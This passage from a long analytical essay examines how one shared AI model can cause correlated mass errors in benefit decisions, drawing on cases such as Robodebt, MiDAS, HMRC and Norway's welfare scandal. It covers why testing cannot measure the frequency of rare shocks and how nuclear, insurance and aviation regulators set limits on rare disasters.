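| Waymo, flooded roads | unknown, 3,791 cars | unknown | up to 4 years | restrictions the same day, final remedy later | hidden fault with an outside trigger |

Both times run from the start of the faulty practice, except that for flooded roads the time until put right runs from the event.

The total number of wrong decisions is roughly the number made each month multiplied by the number of months before someone stops the system. Robodebt produced about 10,000 unsound debts a month for 52 months. MiDAS produced about 2,000 wrong findings a month for 22 months, and HMRC made about 4,700 wrong suspensions a month for three months. HMRC made mistakes more than twice as fast as MiDAS but ended with a third as many. In the running example, a faulty rule that affected 1% of claims would add about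 2,500 failures if it lasted as long as HMRC's rollout, and about 18,000 if it lasted as long as MiDAS.

### Do human officials make independent mistakes?

If a thousand officials each have their own habits and blind spots, their errors should partly cancel in the yearly total. An agency that replaces them with one model might lose this benefit.

There is good evidence that people judge the same case differently. *Noise* (Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, 2021) describes an audit at an insurance company where underwriters independently set premiums for the same cases. Executives expected any two underwriters to differ by about 10%, but the median difference was 55%. This is bad for customers, because their premium depends heavily on who handles the file. The insurer may still be about right overall, because premiums set too high for some customers can offset those set too low for others.

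In the running example, suppose 200 officials decide 5,000 claims each, and every official's error rate swings by 100% from year to year, independently of the others. The individual swings mostly cancel, so the overall rate swings by about 7%, and the worst year has about 1,210 failures. When a single model's error rate swung by 100%, the worst year had about 5,300 failures.

Employing 200 officials instead of one model makes the worst year milder only if their error rates are largely independent. If changes to their shared handbook also move all 200 error rates up or down together, with a swing of 20%, the worst year rises to about 1,650, slightly more than the 1,600 or so for a single model with the same swing.

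A noise audit can't rule out such a shared influence because it compares people's judgments with one another, not with the right answer. If every underwriter charged a certain kind of business twice what they should, the audit would show perfect agreement. Tan and colleagues found the same problem with language models that give the same wrong answer every time.

Michigan's records contain some direct evidence of shared human error. Partway through its review of cases that had involved staff, the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency had examined 14,454 and reversed 6,872. In 72% of those reversals, the original decision had spread a claimant's wages over a whole quarter to show that the claimant had worked while claiming benefit, nearly the same arithmetic as in Robodebt, according to the agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations*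 (2017). So about a third of the examined cases had gone wrong for the same reason, even though staff had taken part in them.

The US Department of Labor had disallowed the averaging, so the agency reversed these cases unless the employer supplied week-by-week wages, which were often hard to obtain. The reversals show that many decisions lacked the same piece of evidence, but some of those claimants may still have worked in the weeks in question.

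Staff involvement still seems to have helped, since the final reversal rate was 44% for cases with an investigator and 85% for cases without one. But the agency did not refer cases at random, so the two groups may have differed from the start. A lower error rate also does not mean that the remaining errors were independent.

Robodebt also began as a manual process. In its first year, staff worked through about 100,000 mismatches by hand, using the method planned for the automated online system. When the agency later searched for unsound debts, it first left out the ones from this period. Adding them, along with some others that its records system had missed, brought in more than 97,000 debts based on averaging. The Ombudsman does not say how many of these came from the manual phase, but staff could evidently apply the rule on a large scale before the process was automated.

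Until 2019, Norway's welfare administration wrongly penalised people who took sickness benefit and certain other payments with them to other European countries. Caseworkers, prosecutors, defence lawyers and judges all misread the European rules, and courts sent innocent people to prison as a result. Each stage was supposed to check the one before it, but the checks could not catch the error because everyone involved had learned the same wrong reading of the law.

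The underpayment of British state pensions was less uniform. The pensions department underpaid more than 100,000 people, mostly women, in errors going back to 1985. Its staff had to apply complicated rules largely by hand, and many of them made different mistakes on particular files. But the difficulty of the work kept the error rate high for all of them for decades, so this case resembles a steady high error rate more than a shock.

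Real offices make both correlated and independent errors, in a balance that probably varies a lot, so it would be wrong to compare an automated agency with an imaginary office of independent officials. Errors are more scattered in an office where staff use their own judgment, while an office that enforces a detailed rulebook behaves more like a single model. People rightly want consistency for the sake of fairness, but it makes a mistake in the rulebook more harmful.

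### Do people who consult AI take over its errors?

Human errors could also become more alike if many people ask the same few models for advice. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) looks for this effect on Metaculus, a website where people estimate the probability of future events. It examines whether models share errors, whether the crowd moved toward the models' forecasts, and whether the crowd's biases came to resemble the models'.

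For the first part, Spiro asked three older models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, for forecasts on 568 questions with known outcomes. He scored each error as the forecast probability minus the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, or 0.78 after excluding questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training. Spiro compares this with the 0.1 to 0.3 usually cited for human forecasters and concludes that the three models are effectively one forecaster with random noise added.

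A correlation of 0.77 between forecasters' errors is weak evidence of shared misconceptions, because the outcome is part of every forecaster's error. If two people independently wrote down random numbers between 0 and 1 on questions where the answer is yes half the time, their errors would have a correlation of 0.75, although they share no bias. The outcome has a variance of 0.25 and appears in both errors, while each person's random number adds a separate variance of about 0.083, so the correlation is 0.25/(0.25 + 0.083). The comparison with human forecasters is fair only if the lower figures come from similar yes-or-no questions.

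The direction of the errors is better evidence of shared bias. All three models overestimated the probability of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. Someone who consulted all three would therefore tend to get three estimates biased toward "yes".

Spiro then tested whether the Metaculus crowd had followed the models. He used 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT launched at the end of November 2022. For each, he compared the crowd's last forecast before November with its first from February 2023 onward. The crowd moved toward the models' forecasts, but both could have been moving toward the truth as news came in. Spiro therefore estimated how much the crowd moved toward the models separately from how much it moved toward the actual outcome.

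The remaining effect was small and uncertain. For every 10 percentage points between the crowd's earlier forecast and the models', the crowd moved about 0.2 points toward the models, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.3 to 0.7. Spiro acknowledges that the test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of that size. The crowd was also much more accurate than the models, with an average squared error of 0.084 compared with 0.161 for the best model, so its members had little reason to defer to AI.

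The timing is a more basic problem, because the second forecast often dates from early 2023, when ChatGPT was only a few months old. The three models used as a proxy for AI advice came out later, so forecasters could not have consulted them. Spiro also had no record of who used AI. The null result is some evidence of how skilled forecasters behaved in the first months of ChatGPT, but it provides very little evidence about caseworkers who have a model open all day.

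In the third part, Spiro compared the topics on which people and models were too confident that something would happen. Before ChatGPT's release, their patterns across five topics were already similar, with a correlation of 0.87. On technology questions, both the crowd and the models overestimated the chance of "yes" by about 25 percentage points. The similarity disappeared after the release, though it would be expected to increase if people were copying AI. With five topics and only 60 questions in the later period, this change could easily be due to chance.

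Spiro thinks the models learned their biases from human writing. The idea is plausible, but the data are thin, with only 16 technology questions from before ChatGPT. If a crowd leans the same way before anyone has consulted a model, its members' errors were not independent even without AI. AI advice could then strengthen an existing shared error without introducing a new one.

### Why the known cases cannot give the frequency of shocks

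Every case here became large or visible enough for someone to investigate it. These cases give some evidence of how mass failures develop, but they can't be used to estimate how likely an agency is to have one next year.

To calculate how often these failures happen, one would need to know how many comparable systems ran without one. Ten known disasters in a year would mean a 1% risk if there were 1,000 similar systems, and 10% if there were 100. Nobody keeps a complete list of systems that make mass decisions, and people disagree about which ones to call automated, as in the child benefit dispute.

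Smaller shocks are also missing. If the agency's error rate rose by half for a year, it would make 1,500 mistakes in a million decisions instead of 1,000. Each of the extra 500 claimants would see only one wrong letter. These errors would be very unlikely to prompt a national inquiry, even though the total would be well above the 1,080 mistakes the agency would expect in its worst year if errors were independent.

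Detecting a mass failure can depend on luck and on outsiders. The Detail's *Calls for inquiry as faulty Home Office data leaves thousands* recounts how journalists at the Northern Irish news site and at the Guardian revealed the scale of the child benefit suspensions. HMRC had seen the rise in phone calls by then, but formal complaints about child benefit had not increased, so it would have noticed nothing unusual if it had monitored only complaints.

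Failures that take money away from people are easier to notice than most. A family whose regular payment stops will usually call someone. A person whose first application is wrongly rejected may believe the rejection letter, and someone who is overpaid has little reason to report it. An agency could make both kinds of mistake for years without either appearing in the table.

Because of how they were selected, these cases are also unrepresentative in size and duration. A bad update that engineers withdraw within an hour leads to no official inquiry, so the typical fault is probably smaller and shorter than the cases here. But the list also omits faults that nobody has found yet, and some of those may have lasted longer than any listed here.

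Safety recalls are a partial exception, since carmakers report defects to a regulator even when nobody has been hurt. Waymo's flooded-road recall followed a single event with an empty car, whereas a comparable error in a benefits office would be very unlikely to lead to a public inquiry. Waymo's three recalls in about six months suggest that shared faults are not especially rare in a fleet that gets frequent software updates. But a company can report only the faults it has noticed, and the flooding flaw may have been in the software for four years before Waymo noticed it.

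## Can testing reveal a shared fault before the bad year?

Testing can reveal a shared fault already in the model if some of the test cases trigger it. But even a very large test covers only the conditions under which it is run, so it cannot show how often faulty updates or unusual claims will arrive in later years.

A modest test is enough to reveal a fault that is already there. In the earlier example of a fault with a 1% yearly probability, the agency's model gets about 0.09% of claims wrong in an ordinary year and 1.1% in a bad one. A tester with 1,000 typical claims and the correct decision for each would find about one error in the ordinary version and 11 in the faulty one. Faults that the agency has not installed yet are harder to detect, as are flaws that stay harmless until conditions change, as with Waymo's cars and flooded roads.

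### A million cases under one set of conditions

Suppose the agency tests its current version on a million claims and finds 1,000 errors. It now knows that version's error rate to within about 3%. But every test case went through the same version with the same instructions and the same mix of claims, so the test is a single draw from the distribution of yearly error rates. If the rate swings by 20% from year to year and next year's conditions are unrelated to this year's, more cases soon stop helping:

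| Test cases, all under one set of conditions | Uncertainty about this version's rate | Typical gap between the tested rate and next year's |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 32% | 42% |
| 1,000,000 | 3.2% | 28% |
| 100,000,000 | 0.3% | 28% |

Both columns give standard deviations as a share of the average error rate. The variance of the gap has three parts: chance variation in the test, the swing that affected the test, and the swing that will affect next year. Only the first shrinks as the test grows. The two swings remain, and at 20% each they combine to 28%. An agency that already knew its long-run average could predict next year's rate to within 20%, and more testing under present conditions would not improve that prediction.

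Testing under more conditions helps much more than testing more cases. If the agency ran 10,000 cases under each of ten unrelated sets of conditions, it would know its long-run average to within about 12%. If it ran a hundred million cases under one set, it would know that average only to within 20%.

### Counting clean years

For rare shocks, the agency's main evidence is the number of years without one. If the yearly probability of a shock is w and years are independent, the probability of ten years without a shock is (1 − w)^10, which is 5% when w is about 26%. An agency with ten such years can therefore rule out, at 95% confidence, only yearly probabilities above about 26%. Twenty years without a shock lower that limit to 14%, and a hundred lower it to 3%. Ruling out yearly probabilities above one in 200 takes 598 years without a shock.

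A less demanding calculation estimates only the probability of a shock next year. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, considered a software-building method that had succeeded in all n uses so far. For someone who began with no opinion about the method, the probability that the next use succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). If we count years instead of uses, ten clean years leave a one-in-12 chance of a shock in the eleventh. Reducing that chance to one in 200 takes 198 clean years, about a third of the 598 required by the more demanding calculation but still too long to be practical.

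Littlewood and Strigini also show that, for an observer with no useful prior knowledge of a system, one that has run without failure for some time has an even chance of running that long again without failing. Anyone who is much more confident than that after a short test must have had most of that confidence beforehand. An agency may reasonably have such confidence if it has good evidence about how its supplier builds and checks updates, but the ten years without failure then add almost nothing to it.

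A year should count as clean only if the agency would also have noticed a shock. Michigan's fraud system ran for 22 months before the state stopped its automatic decisions. Someone who judged it only by whether it was still running would have counted at least one clean year.

### What aircraft software taught engineers about testing

Engineers faced this problem with the software that controls aircraft. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to see a failure in testing if a system had a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system runs for an average of ten billion hours between failures, so the expected wait for one failure is more than a million years when testing a single copy, or 114 years when testing 10,000 copies at once.

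Extra copies shorten the wait because each one receives its own inputs. Ten thousand copies of the agency's model would process more claims, but they would all run during the same year, so a faulty update would not arrive any sooner.

Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that receive inputs slowly but that testers can run quickly. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, 1.3 years of testing would be enough even for their one-in-a-billion target. This exception applies to the agency's errors on single claims, because it can test claims much faster than people file them. But it can't speed up real years, and simulating them would require knowing what is likely to happen to the software, the law and the claimants.

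They also examined backup systems in which three separately written programs vote. Suppose each program runs once a second and fails once in a million runs. If the failures are independent, the chance that two programs fail together within an hour is about one in 100 million. Without that assumption, the chance could be anything from zero to about 1%. Narrowing this range would take an enormous amount of testing. If joint failures happened once in ten million hours, a century of testing would probably not produce one.

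Butler and Finelli conclude that experiments can refute independence between programs' failures but can never confirm it for extremely reliable systems. In the best-known refutation, Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, close to the agency's error rate, and failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. This is dependence between programs given the same input, so for the agency it concerns how useful a second model would be as a check. Butler and Finelli's reasoning still applies to shared faults, because a long run without joint failures is weak evidence that failures are independent.

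Fixing each fault as it appears does not solve the problem. Littlewood and Strigini point out that testers find the frequent faults first, so each improvement takes longer than the last. They cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. A fix can also introduce a new fault worse than the old one. Every update also makes the agency's earlier clean years weaker evidence, because they were recorded with software it no longer uses.

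In their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini say that cheaper computing had made very long tests feasible, which makes other doubts more important, such as whether the answers a test counts as correct are right. An agency should share that doubt. If Norway's welfare administration had tested a model on sickness benefit claims from people who went abroad, its lawyers would have supplied the expected answers, and the test would have marked the shared misreading of European law as correct, however many claims it covered.

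Arguments about one-in-a-billion failures also apply to an agency that worries about one bad year in 200, because they depend on how the tolerated frequency of failure compares with the amount of experience, and the agency gains only one year of experience a year. Littlewood and Strigini deny having set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show, since the limit depends on the system and on the other evidence about it.

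### Can versions, sites or weeks stand in for years?

Counting versions instead of years does not give an agency more evidence if each version carries an equal and independent risk. An agency that installs a new version every month would have 120 clean versions after ten clean years, but a yearly risk of one in 200 is only about one in 2,400 per version. Ruling out a higher risk than that would take about 7,200 clean versions, which is still 600 years.

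Other agencies' records add much more evidence when their systems are unrelated. Sixty agencies with unrelated systems would accumulate 600 clean years in a decade without failures. If all sixty rented the same model, however, one faulty update could reach them all in the same year, so their clean decade would provide little more evidence than a single agency's.

The other agencies must also be similar enough. Littlewood and Strigini note that such comparisons can go wrong because the sample is small or because the new system may not belong to the population the sample came from. They ask whether building an automatic landing system is similar to building the software that carries out a pilot's commands, and say that nobody has a convincing measure of similarity for software. It is also not obvious that a housing agency's experience with a model should reassure a pensions agency.

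Weekly data are more useful for measuring ordinary swings in the error rate than for counting shocks, but the size of the weekly swing doesn't by itself determine the size of the yearly one. Suppose the weekly rate swings by 20%. If each week's rate is independent, good and bad weeks mostly cancel, so the yearly rate swings by only 2.8% and the agency's worst year has about 1,110 failures. If all the weeks in a year rise and fall together, the yearly rate also swings by 20% and the worst year has about 1,600. An agency using weekly data must therefore check how long bad spells last, and a year of data can't reveal spells that last several years.

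### Estimating ρ from grouped counts

With a series of yearly totals, the agency can estimate ρ by counting pairs. A year with 700 failures contains 700 × 699 / 2 pairs of claims that both failed, out of about 500 billion pairs in all. Frey and McNeil average this share over the years to estimate the probability that two loans in the same year both default, which they call π₂. The correlation is then:

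ρ = (π₂ − p²) / (p − p²)

For the earlier series of 700, 900, 1,000, 1,100 and 1,300 failures, the average share is 0.000001039. Subtracting p², which is 0.000001, and dividing by 0.000999 gives 0.000039, which agrees with the earlier figure of 0.00004. This method gives a slightly low answer on average because it estimates p from the same five years, and their totals lie closer to their own mean than to the true one. The same calculation works for totals grouped by version if the agency expects versions to differ.

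The larger problem is that five years provide only five observations of the yearly rate, even though they contain five million decisions. If the yearly rates are roughly normally distributed, these counts give a 95% confidence interval for the swing of 13% to 64%. The beta-binomial worst year could then have from about 1,400 to 3,400 failures. Twenty years with the same spread would narrow that range to about 1,500 to 2,000.

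Frey and McNeil tested estimates of default correlation on simulated loans. They generated 20 years of defaults from a known model, estimated the correlation, and repeated this 5,000 times for each setting. For loans with a 19% default probability, the typical error was about a third of the true correlation. For loans with a 1.1% default probability, it was between 48% and 63% of the true correlation, depending on the method and the model. Maximum likelihood, which picks the parameter values that make the observed counts most probable, was more accurate than counting pairs, especially when defaults were rare. It was more accurate even when the simulated rates did not follow the beta distribution it assumed.

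All the models in that experiment were smooth, so the results are too optimistic for an agency with a rare fault. If a fault has a 1% chance of occurring each year, 82% of 20-year records contain no bad year. An agency with one of those records would see about 900 failures a year, with only chance variation, and would estimate a correlation near zero and a worst year of about 980 failures. The true correlation is 0.001, and the true worst year has 10,900 failures.

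### Pooling failures from many plants

A nuclear plant has spare pumps and generators so that one can fail safely, but this helps only if the spares don't fail for the same reason. Safety analysts therefore estimate what share of failures come from common causes. Data on these shared faults are scarce, so nuclear engineers pool records from many plants.

The simplest version is Fleming's beta-factor model, which *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026) describes as still the default in standards such as IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems. It divides a component's failure rate λ into an independent part and a part from events that disable the whole group:

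λ = λ_ind + λ_ccf

beta factor = λ_ccf / λ

At a beta factor of 10%, one failure in ten comes from a shared event. (This beta is unrelated to the beta distribution.) American regulators mostly use a more detailed version, the alpha-factor model, which separately estimates how often a failure event disables exactly two components, exactly three, and so on.

*Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the estimates that Idaho National Laboratory makes for the US nuclear regulator. When a motor-driven pump in a pair fails to start, both pumps fail in about 1.1% of cases. The share is 3.5% when the cause is environmental, such as debris or heat, and 1.9% when it is human error. No single plant would see enough double failures to estimate these shares.

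Even the pooled record now gains few new events. American plants had 164 common-cause events in 1997–2001 but only 13 in 2017–2020, two of which disabled a whole group. The decline is good for safety, but Ma and colleagues warn that it will make estimates harder. The analysts can't compensate by pooling all component types, because the types differ too much. Their starting estimates, before they add data specific to each type, are two to three times the generic ones for strainers, which filter water, and 40% to 70% below the generic ones for pumps.

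An agency using the beta factor would also need a figure for the size of common events. If 10% of its expected failures are common, these events cause an average of 100 failures a year. That average could come from one event a century with 10,000 failures, as in the 1% fault, or one event a decade with 1,000. The worst year would have about 10,900 failures in the first case and about 1,970 in the second. Size is less of a problem in the nuclear version because a group of pumps has only a few members, whereas a shared fault in the agency could spoil anything from two claims to a million.

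Ma and colleagues make a distinction about digital controls that fits the agency better. Two redundant computers may fail together, which is the usual sense of common-cause failure, or one digital fault may disable many pieces of equipment that depend on it. They recommend including that dependence explicitly in the plant model instead of estimating it as a share of all failures. The agency has one model that handles every claim, so its analysts would list what the claims share, such as the software version, guidance notes and income data, and estimate how often each item goes wrong and how many claims it would spoil.

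### What could replace those records for AI?

The agency can cause a fault on purpose in a test to measure how many claims it would spoil. Suppose testers put an outdated income limit into the model's guidance, run 10,000 claims and find 600 errors. They then know that a month with the wrong limit would produce about 5,000 failures. They could do this in a day, before anyone makes the mistake in real use.

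Software engineers have long tested systems by fault injection, and several groups have recently applied it to AI agents. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) borrows from Netflix's practice of deliberately breaking parts of its own running systems. *AgentCheck* (2026) replaces the answers an agent receives from its software tools with faulty ones. It tested five agent configurations on twelve types of fault, with ten trials each. On average, the agents passed 86% to 100% of trials when a tool malfunctioned, depending on the fault, but only 42% to 52% when it returned poor-quality data. This is worrying for benefits work, where plausible but misleading records, like HMRC's flight data, can do more harm than a database that is obviously down.

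The usual score for such tests can hide a large change in failures. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) divides accuracy under faults by ordinary accuracy, so that 1 means no loss. If a fault cut the agency's accuracy from 99.9% to 98.9%, the score would be 0.99, even though failures would rise elevenfold, from 1,000 to 11,000 over a full year. For systems with low error rates, the ratio of the two error rates is more informative.

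Tests with shifted inputs can also predict total errors if only the mix of known claim types changes. Once the agency has measured its error rate on each type, it can calculate the total for any mix, including one with three times as many two-country claims. Results from unfamiliar inputs are harder to use. A mechanical engineer who overloads a part without breaking it can infer that it will hold under a normal load. Littlewood and Strigini argue that software has no comparable measure of stress, so they regard stress tests mainly as a way to find bugs. Conditions can also cause more trouble together than separately. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) gives the example of lightning and storms, which can occur alone but often coincide, and notes that risk models often leave out such dependence.

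None of these tests shows how often a fault will occur. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) comes closer by matching its mix of injected faults to incidents found in 1,774 code repositories. It studies agents that reach their tools through MCP, a common standard for connecting models to other software. It also distinguishes permanent faults from passing and recurring ones, which matters because a fault's duration largely determines how many claims it spoils. Incident records can show which faults are more common than others but, like the known mass failures, they can't give a yearly probability.

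Risk models for AI therefore have to rely on judgement to estimate how often shocks occur. Researchers have proposed adapting the nuclear industry's methods, for example in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025). *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) asks experts for probabilities, represents their uncertainty with beta distributions and runs many simulations. It treats a shared cause as a single event on which several others depend, much as the mixture model gives all the claims in a year one error rate. This is the right structure for a common shock, but the result can't be better than the experts' guesses about how often the shock occurs. These guesses can be too low, as the malaria researchers' usually were.

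*R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, multiplies the probability of failure by the probability that a failure causes harm and by the average severity of that harm. The product is an average, so it doesn't by itself show how bad the worst year could be. *R-BED* requires evaluators to disclose failures that share a cause, and states that none of its formulas is a validated forecasting model. Nagaraj and Lee likewise say that the central open problem is fitting their model to data from real deployments.

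Shared incident records would be the closest substitute for the nuclear database. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 2011 that their field had missed an opportunity by not documenting two decades of experience with software and the methods for checking it. If 100 unrelated agencies had reported every year, including years when nothing went wrong, they would have accumulated 600 agency-years in six years. With no shocks, that record would rule out a yearly probability of a shock above 0.5% at 95% confidence. With one shock, the limit would be 0.8%. But agencies that rent their models from the same few providers are not unrelated, so the record would also have to show which model each one used.

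## What per-case error rate keeps the worst year tolerable?

A sceptic could object that the worst year doesn't matter, because a family that wrongly loses its benefit is no worse off when ten thousand other families lose theirs in the same month. If each wrong refusal does the same harm whatever happens to other claimants, the harm in a year is proportional to the number of failures. Its average then depends only on n and p, so correlation doesn't change it.

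Choosing a system with a steadier yearly error count can mean harming more people on average. Suppose one system makes 1,000 independent errors a year. Another makes 800 in an ordinary year but has a 1% yearly chance of a shock that adds 10,000, so it averages 900. An agency that chooses the first system for its steadiness accepts, on average, 100 more wrong decisions a year, or 10,000 more over a century, and it should be able to say what it gets in return.

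Safety officials have also disagreed about whether to give large accidents extra weight. The British Health and Safety Executive (HSE) wrote *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, since withdrawn, for its inspectors of chemical sites where a major accident could happen. It noted that research had questioned the extra weight, and told inspectors to judge by the expected number of deaths instead. But HSE's *COMAH Safety Reports* quotes legal guidance that inspectors should consider "large numbers of people being killed in one go" when they decide whether a safety measure costs too much for what it achieves.

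### Why 10,000 failures at once can be worse

A wrong refusal does more damage the longer it lasts, and it lasts longer when more people are waiting for a correction. The objection's assumption that harm simply adds up is therefore weak.

Suppose the agency's appeals office can correct 1,500 decisions a year, and ordinary errors take up 900 of those. A shock then adds 10,000 wrong refusals at once. The office can clear only 600 extra cases a year, so the backlog lasts almost 17 years. It averages 5,000 people over that time, so claimants wait a total of about 83,000 years. A shock of 1,000 takes 20 months to clear and causes about 830 years of waiting. Ten such shocks, far enough apart for the office to recover each time, cause about 8,300. One large shock therefore causes ten times as much waiting as ten small ones with the same total number of errors. Some of that waiting falls on people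 whose cases were unaffected by the fault but who appealed after it.

The calculation assumes that the appeals office stays the same size for 17 years, which no real agency would allow. HMRC closed 93% of the eligible child benefit cases within about two months of halting its programme, so the calculation overstates the damage where the government can move staff quickly. It fits Robodebt better, because staff had to go through the debts one by one.

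The same argument works for the smoother models. If part of the yearly harm grows with the square of the total, its average depends on the average squared total, which is the mean squared plus the variance. This is 1,000,000 + 999 with independent errors and about 2,000,000 with ρ = 0.001, so the correlation roughly doubles that part of the expected harm. Correlation therefore matters even to someone who cares only about expected harm.

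Delay can also make a reversible harm permanent. A tenant who waits three years for back pay has probably lost a flat they might have kept if the money had come within six weeks. Some harms are irreversible from the start, like the prison sentences in the Norwegian benefits case. The sceptic's argument is stronger for these, since a thousand wrongful sentences spread over many years seem no less terrible than a thousand in one year.

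Compensation runs out as well. Suppose the agency's budget covers 2,000 compensation payments a year. With independent errors, it pays everyone. With the 1% fault, a bad year has about 10,900 failures, and 8,900 people get nothing unless the government finds more money. Both systems average 1,000 errors a year, but the fault leaves an average of 89 people a year uncompensated, compared with practically none when errors are independent. A private firm might go bankrupt, and its earlier good years would not help the people it owed. A public agency would probably survive, but it could lose the public's trust. HSE counts public outcry and loss of confidence in the regulator among the reasons society's concern about an accident is greater than the number of deaths alone would suggest.

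### Why scattered errors can last longer

However, ten thousand people with the same complaint are easier to notice than ten thousand with different ones. Once the agency knows the faulty rule, it can search its files for every decision that used it, which it can't do for unrelated mistakes.

This could outweigh the delay. Suppose the agency eventually corrects 90% of the errors from a shared fault but only 20% of scattered ones, because most people with a scattered error never appeal. A shock of 10,000 errors then leaves 1,000 people permanently wronged, while 1,000 scattered errors a year for ten years leave 8,000. These percentages are invented, but the gap between them is plausible. The British pensions department's varied errors went back to 1985, whereas HMRC noticed its flight-data problem within about ten weeks.

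Shared faults are not always noticed, however, as the Norwegian misreading of European law and Waymo's flooded-road flaw showed. Faults that take something away from many people quickly are probably easier to notice, but they are also the most likely to overwhelm an appeals office. An agency trying to limit harm in its worst year should therefore not treat a steady low total as proof that all is well, since some errors may not have been counted.

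### How other fields limit rare disasters

Regulators in other fields have had to decide how often a very bad outcome may happen. The approach differs between the British safety regulator, the European Union's insurance law and the American aviation regulator.

HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, from 2001, sets limits for one person's risk and separate limits for large accidents. A member of the public should not face a yearly risk of death above one in 10,000 from an activity imposed in the wider interest of society. For workers the limit is one in 1,000. If the risk is as low as one in a million, HSE would not usually ask for further reductions. These individual limits do not cap the total number of deaths. If a million people each faced a yearly risk of one in 10,000, about 100 would die every year without anyone's risk exceeding the limit. HSE recognises that a low average risk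 to each person can still add up to a total that the public won't accept.

HSE regards the risk from an industrial site as intolerable if the site has more than a one-in-5,000 chance each year of an accident that kills 50 or more people. Officials took this limit from one past decision, in which government ministers judged the risk from a group of industrial installations at Canvey Island, on the Thames, to be just tolerable after improvements. HSE calls its criteria guidelines and warns that this one may not be valid even for a burst dam or a crush in a stadium, let alone for wrong benefit decisions.

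The form of the criterion is more useful to the agency than the number. It pairs an accident's size with a frequency, and the agency can extend it to other sizes. The withdrawn guidance did this by assuming that an accident ten times as deadly must be ten times as rare, which would allow a site an accident with 500 deaths once in 50,000 years. This rule gives large accidents no extra weight, because the expected number of deaths per year stays the same. A regulator especially averse to large accidents would require them to be rarer still.

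The one-in-200 convention for the worst year comes from European insurance law. Solvency II (*Directive 2009/138/EC*, 2009), which is still in force, sets how much capital insurers in the European Union must hold. EIOPA's *Calculation of the Solvency Capital Requirement* gives the text of Article 101 of the directive, which sets the requirement equal to the value-at-risk of the insurer's own funds at a confidence level of 99.5% over one year. This means the insurer should have enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 200.

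This standard limits how much an insurer may risk relative to its capital, so an insurer with more capital may take larger risks. Similarly, the agency can either reduce the number of failures in its worst year or pay for an appeals office large enough to handle them. For existing business, the insurer's required capital covers only unexpected losses. The agency's equivalent is the gap between its average and worst years, which is about 80 failures if errors are independent and about 4,300 if ρ = 0.001. Staff hired to handle those 4,300 extra failures would have little to do in most years.

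Aviation is stricter. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance on certifying large aeroplanes, defines a catastrophic failure as one that would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the aeroplane. The regulation it explains requires such a failure to be extremely improbable, which the guidance puts at about one in a billion per flight hour. At that rate, a thousand aeroplanes of one type, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would suffer a given failure about once in 330 years.

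The regulation also requires that no single failure cause a catastrophe. Designers have to assume that any one part can fail on any flight, "regardless of its probability", and show that the aeroplane survives. The FAA allows only narrow exceptions. It also treats a set of failures as a single failure if the manufacturer can't show that they are independent, for example because they share a common cause. If the same bad fuel could stop two pumps, losing both counts as a single failure.

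This definition would treat a faulty agency update that spoils 10,000 claims as a single failure, and nobody could win approval by arguing that such an update was unlikely. The rule would need adapting, because wrong benefit decisions rarely kill anyone and someone would have to decide how many amount to a catastrophe. But the other two standards fail because the agency cannot measure the probability of a rare shock, and this rule avoids that problem.

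The FAA also has rules for failures that nobody notices. If one could contribute to a disaster when something else goes wrong, manufacturers must eliminate it where practical and otherwise shorten the time it can stay hidden. One accepted test is that the failure rate multiplied by this time should not exceed 1/1,000. If a hidden fault entered the agency's software once in a hundred years on average, the agency would have to find each one within a tenth of a year, or about five weeks, which is half the time HMRC took to notice its problem.

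### Working back from a limit of 1,000 failures

Suppose the agency's appeals office can handle 1,000 failures a year, and the agency decides that no more than one year in 200 may exceed that number. At an error rate of 0.1%, about half of all years would exceed it, even with independent errors, so the average rate has to be lower.

With independent errors, the worst year lies 2.58 standard deviations above the mean, and for rare errors the standard deviation is practically the square root of the mean. If m is the expected number of failures, the limit requires:

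m + 2.58 × √m = 1,000

This is a quadratic equation in √m. Its solution is √m = 30.4, so m is about 922 and the allowed error rate is 0.092%. The agency has to cut its errors by only 8%.

If the error rate also swings from year to year, the worst year is close to a fixed multiple of the average. In the beta-binomial model with a swing of 100%, the rate is almost exponentially distributed, so the probability that it exceeds x times its mean is e^(−x). This equals one in 200 when x is the natural logarithm of 200, or 5.3. Dividing 1,000 failures by 5.3 gives an average of about 189. Chance variation within the year lowers this to 188, so the allowed error rate is about 0.019%.

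For a swing of 50%, the corresponding probability is:

e^(−4x) × [1 + 4x + (4x)²/2 + (4x)³/6]

The 4 comes from the parameter α, which is about 1/c² when errors are rare. The probability falls to one in 200 at x = 2.74. After the same small correction, the agency can average up to 363 failures, a rate of 0.036%.

The table repeats the calculation for ten million decisions a year, first with the same limit of 1,000 failures and then with a limit ten times as high:

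| Swing in the error rate c | Worst year as a multiple of the average | Allowed rate, 1 million decisions, limit 1,000 | Allowed rate, 10 million decisions, limit 1,000 | Allowed rate, 10 million decisions, limit 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 1.08 | 0.092% | 0.0092% | 0.097% |
| 10% | 1.3 | 0.077% | 0.0077% | 0.078% |
| 20% | 1.6 | 0.062% | 0.0062% | 0.063% |
| 50% | 2.8 | 0.036% | 0.0036% | 0.036% |
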